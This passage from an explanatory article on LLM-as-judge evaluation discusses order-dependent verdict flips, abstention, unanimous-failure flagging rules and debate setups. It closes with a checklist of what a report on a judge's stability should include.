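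Singh suggests the record leaves out distinctions that the final call can't recover. In the library case, a record might state that thirty people heard an author read but omit that they "dropped in", as a careless paraphrase might. But the lock also adds a call and separates the stages, so the experiment can't show which change caused the harm.

Noise is another possible cause. Neither judge was fully repeatable, and Singh ran each order only once, so a fresh record could differ from the previous one even without a swap. In the pointwise lock, the separate assessments can't depend on answer order, so its flips must come from the final comparison or from random variation. Repeating each procedure in the same order would have separated these two causes. In either case, the record is worth keeping for later review, but the judge should see the original answers when it decides.

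### Declining to decide

A judge can abstain when its verdicts disagree across versions or when a risk score such as SCUR is high. Chlon, Karim and Awada's rule bases abstention on how much the judge's probabilities vary between orders. Abstaining lowers the error rate among the remaining verdicts but leaves some cases undecided, so a tester should report both the error rate and the number of cases decided. In the invented example, judging each pair in both orders and abstaining on every disagreement cuts the error rate from 24% of 100 pairs to about 18% of the 80 decided.

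*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes a related rule at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for teachers and students. Its monitoring system flags an output only if every repeated run of the judge fails it. Together with different judge models and softer grading criteria, this rule cut confirmed false alarms by 99% and raised the share of flags that were correct from 0.6% to 49%. All 21 evaluators still caught every case in a test set of egregious failures.

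Russell changed three things at once, so the unanimous rule may account for only part of the improvement. The rule also makes it harder to catch real failures. If a judge fails a subtly bad output 70% of the time and its runs are independent, all three runs will fail it only 34% of the time. An egregious output that the judge fails every time will still fail under the rule, so the test set can't show how many subtler failures the system now misses.

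### What to report

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing judges. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends checking whether repeated scores agree, comparing the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure, and using more than one judge. Google also warns about position bias.

The way software handles unreadable verdicts can also affect the measured gain. Yang and colleagues tried debates in which two judges rebutted each other, and final accuracy was up to 31.7 percentage points higher than in the first round. But their program had recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as A and hadn't saved the original text, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from debating and how much from judges producing readable verdicts later. They recommend saving every raw output and intermediate verdict, and publishing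 the rule for handling failures.

The date of the test matters too, because a hosted judge can change. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* describes internal tests in which results from the same evaluation differed by up to 10–15% from one day to the next.

A report on a judge's stability should include:

- The versions used. Print every wording in full, state how many orders the tester ran and how they were chosen, and explain who checked that the versions were equivalent.
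- Repeat agreement, measured on identical input for each version. If the final verdict combines several runs, give the number of runs and the correlation between their errors.
- The flip rate with an interval, before and after any averaging. For 30 flips in 250 independent cases, that would be 12%, with a 95% interval of about 8.5% to 16.6%.
- The direction of the flips, such as 24 towards the first answer and 6 towards the second.
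- Ties, refusals and unreadable outputs, counted separately for each version, with the rule for scoring them. If the judge can abstain, give the share of cases it decided.
- Accuracy on controls whose correct verdict changes. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests testing a judge on, for example, 10 cases that should pass and 20 that should fail, including subtle failures. That is enough to catch a judge that passes everything, but a judge that gets all 20 failures right could still miss up to about 14% of similar ones.
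- The exact model version, date, temperature, reasoning setting and output limit, along with the software that sent the cases and read the verdicts.
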